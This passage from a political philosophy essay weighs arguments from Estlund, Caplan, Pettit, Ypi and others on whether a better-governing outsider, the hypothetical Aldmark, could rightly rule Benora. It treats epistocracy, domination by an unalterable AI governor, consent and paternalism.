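In 2006 the economist Bryan Caplan argued that voters have systematically mistaken beliefs about economics, and that countries should rely less on democracy. The philosopher David Estlund replied in Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) that knowing best does not give people a right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, Catholics would have a right to rule everyone else provided that Catholicism was true, and powerful Catholics would have to convince only themselves.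 In *On Bosses* (2006), also in Cato Unbound, he adds that some rulers can answer his question satisfactorily, but not by saying that they know best.

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) points out that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent rather than medical knowledge. Since most people have never consented to their government, it needs another justification. Estlund requires one that every reasonable point of view could accept. Many mistaken views count as reasonable, but those of crazy or vicious people do not. Rule by the educated fails this test even if they govern better, because a reasonable person could suspect them of biases that nobody has noticed yet.

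Estlund's objection depends on reasonable people being able to doubt the expert. Benorans are supposed to know that Aldmark is able and well disposed, so much of the objection would not apply to them. They could still disagree about what it means to govern well. A devout Benoran, for example, might think that a government should put piety before health or wealth.

Another part of Estlund's theory might help Aldmark. He thinks a refusal to accept someone's authority can be void if refusing is wrong. Suppose a friend has often helped you and now badly needs help cleaning his garage. If it would be wrong to refuse to work under his direction, you have to follow his directions whether or not you agree to. Aldmark could argue that Benorans would be wrong to refuse a ruler who would certainly save thousands of children, and that they therefore have to obey Aldmark. Estlund uses the idea to defend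 democracy, on the conjecture that no undemocratic system could win the agreement of every reasonable point of view. If one could, he would need a different reason to reject it. Even if this argument succeeded, Aldmark would have shown only that Benorans had a duty to obey. It would need a further argument for forcing them to.

Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. His first point is a good objection to the view that numbers alone justify majority rule. Estlund himself denies that a fair procedure is enough. A coin toss between two candidates would give all citizens an equal chance of affecting the result, because none of them could affect it, but hardly anyone would accept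 it in place of an election. People want their decisions to be at least somewhat better than random, so even this defence of democracy depends partly on results.

### Losing a vote and not having one

Christiano defends democracy partly on its record of protecting rights, but he also gives a reason that does not depend on results. He thinks that people are entitled to equal treatment that they can recognise as equal. In a passage that Stilz quotes, he writes that it isn't enough for a government to be just, because justice "must be seen to be done". People without a vote can reasonably suspect that their interests count for less.

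Benorans would have no such suspicion if they knew that Aldmark gave their interests full weight. Two related arguments are less vulnerable to this objection. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks that a vote recognises each person as someone whose view about justice deserves consideration, and the political theorist Charles Beitz thinks that people have an interest in being recognised as equal citizens. Aldmark might study every Benoran's opinions carefully, but it would use them only as evidence, while the opinions of its own voters would decide who governed. Benorans could find this insulting even if they were sure their hospitals would be excellent.

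Valentini objects to any view on which people must not be subject to laws against their will, because it implies that every democracy wrongs the minority it outvotes. Democrats can answer that being outvoted differs from having no vote. Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, grants that democracy does not free people from one another's power, but he thinks democracy may be easier to justify because that power is symmetrical. A Benoran who loses a referendum on a dam had as much power over each of the winners as that person had over her. Under Aldmark's rule, she would have no power over the Aldmark voters who had power over her.

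In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff (2014) bases the duty to obey democratic laws on the same kind of equality. Everyone had an equal say in making the laws, so someone who disobeys them fails to respect the others as equals. Aldmark could give Benorans other good reasons to obey a useful law, but it could not give them this reason.

Symmetry does not require Benora to have its own state. Aldmark could achieve it by annexing Benora and giving every Benoran a vote, as France does for the Libyans in Stilz's invented case. Benorans would need Stilz's or Renzo's argument to object to the annexation.

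Some arguments from equality also depend on how people interact. The philosopher Niko Kolodny defends democracy as part of a broader objection to social hierarchy. As Estlund explains, Kolodny is most concerned about hierarchy among people who share a social setting and feel its effects there. His objection would be strong if Aldmark sent governors who expected Benorans to stand when they entered, but there would be less hierarchy of this kind if machines did the governors' work and few Benorans ever met anyone from Aldmark.

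In *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, Ypi applies equality to relations between peoples. She thinks communities that come into contact have a duty to set up fair terms of association, and that it can be wrong to refuse a fair offer, but that nobody may force the unwilling party to accept. Susan may not assault Lina to make her discuss terms, even if Lina is wrong to refuse. So even if Benora were wrong to turn Aldmark down, Aldmark would have no right to take over.

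An agreement would have to be honest. When Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, the English text gave the British Crown sovereignty, while the Māori text gave it government over the land and promised the chiefs the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship. A well-disposed Aldmark would not exploit such a difference. But Benorans' consent would still answer only half of Ypi's objection. She requires equality both in how an association begins and in how it operates, and Benorans would not have an equal say once Aldmark governed.

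Ypi separates the question of what is wrong with colonialism from the question of what to do, and she concedes that fairer terms afterwards might offset the wrong of imposing them. She also thinks an injustice can end. France's overseas departments of Guadeloupe and Martinique began as colonies, but their residents are now French citizens who elect members of the French parliament, and Ypi sees no continuing colonial injustice there. So she could object to Aldmark's annexation of Benora and still accept that no injustice remained generations later.

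### An outsider that cannot change its mind

The philosopher Philip Pettit objects to domination. Estlund quotes a definition on which one party dominates another in a choice to the extent that it has a power to interfere in that choice which the other does not control. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still dominated, because the master has the power to interfere. Aldmark's good disposition would therefore not answer Pettit's objection. Even if Aldmark were certain never to cut Benora's hospital budget out of spite, it would still have the power to do so.

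Aldmark could try to give up that power by building an AI system to govern Benora under a charter that protects Benorans' interests, then destroying every means of changing the charter or the system. Aldmark's ministers would then have no more control over Benora than Benorans do, so they would no longer dominate it. But the system would still have to make laws, settle disputes and apply the charter to events that nobody foresaw. If the system is an agent with its own judgement, it dominates Benorans on Pettit's definition because they do not control it, whether or not its builders do.

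The charter could instead be so detailed that the system had nothing to decide. Benorans would then face something more like a natural obstacle than a master. But the system would govern badly, since no document can anticipate every epidemic or bank failure. A ruler needs discretion to respond well to new events, and in Pettit's terms that discretion makes it dangerous. If Benorans could revise the charter, they would no longer be dominated, but they would have taken back much of their self-government.

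Estlund doubts that domination is always a problem. No single citizen controls the laws of a democracy, so Pettit's definition seems to imply that each citizen is dominated by the rest. Pettit denies this because he thinks citizens can share control of the law. Estlund is not persuaded, and suggests that such power may be acceptable when everyone has it over everyone else. If he is right, much of what seems wrong with domination by Aldmark is inequality.

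If the same unalterable system also governed Aldmark, nobody in either country would have a vote or any power over anyone else's laws, so the people of Aldmark would no longer stand above Benorans. Someone who cares only about equality between people would then have little to object to, but Pettit's objection would remain and would apply to both countries.

### How much loss these reasons can justify

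If self-government were an absolute right, Benorans would have to reject Aldmark however many of them died as a result. Estlund thinks that few theorists would accept this, and that any weaker claim leaves open how much better a ruler must be to override it. He raises the same question about his own theory, asking why a justification should have to satisfy people who are mistaken if that means giving up laws that are much more just.

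He looks for an answer in how people treat paternalism. Adults are allowed to make their own mistakes, while young children often are not. An adult may overrule a child because the child falls below some level of competence and the adult would prevent serious errors. Being better at deciding would not be enough. A financial adviser may not take over a reasonably sensible client's savings just because she would earn a higher return, and becoming even better at her job would not give her that right.

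Applied to peoples, this would protect a decent Benoran government no matter how much Aldmark improved. Once everyone knows that a takeover will turn out well, an instrumentalist has much less reason to keep a minimum standard. A right against unequal subjection still supports the standard in that case, but Estlund does not say where to set it.

He also warns against taking the comparison too far. An adult who refuses medicine mainly risks her own health, but a voter who helps to defeat a vaccination programme endangers her neighbours' children. People therefore have a weaker claim to share in government than to run their own lives.

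On the scale used earlier, Benora scores 75 if it governs itself with help from Aldmark's AI and 80 under Aldmark's rule, so self-government would have to be worth more than 5 points in itself to justify refusing Aldmark's rule. If Benora had no such help and scored 50, self-government would have to be worth more than 30. The moderate losses that Stilz accepts for the sake of self-government could plausibly include 5 points but perhaps not 30. Some defenders of self-government would refuse to put it on the same scale as hospital beds. They would still have to decide whether to accept Aldmark's offer, and the number of lives at stake would surely affect their answer.

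It also matters who bears the loss. A patient who refuses treatment accepts the consequences for herself. If 60 per cent of Benorans voted to reject Aldmark, the majority might be healthy people in the cities, while most of the extra deaths would be among infants in poor districts. Those infants have no vote, and their parents might have wanted Aldmark to come. The majority could defend its choice much better if it taxed itself to bring the poorest clinics as close as possible to Aldmark's standard, because the people who valued self-government most would then bear more of the loss.
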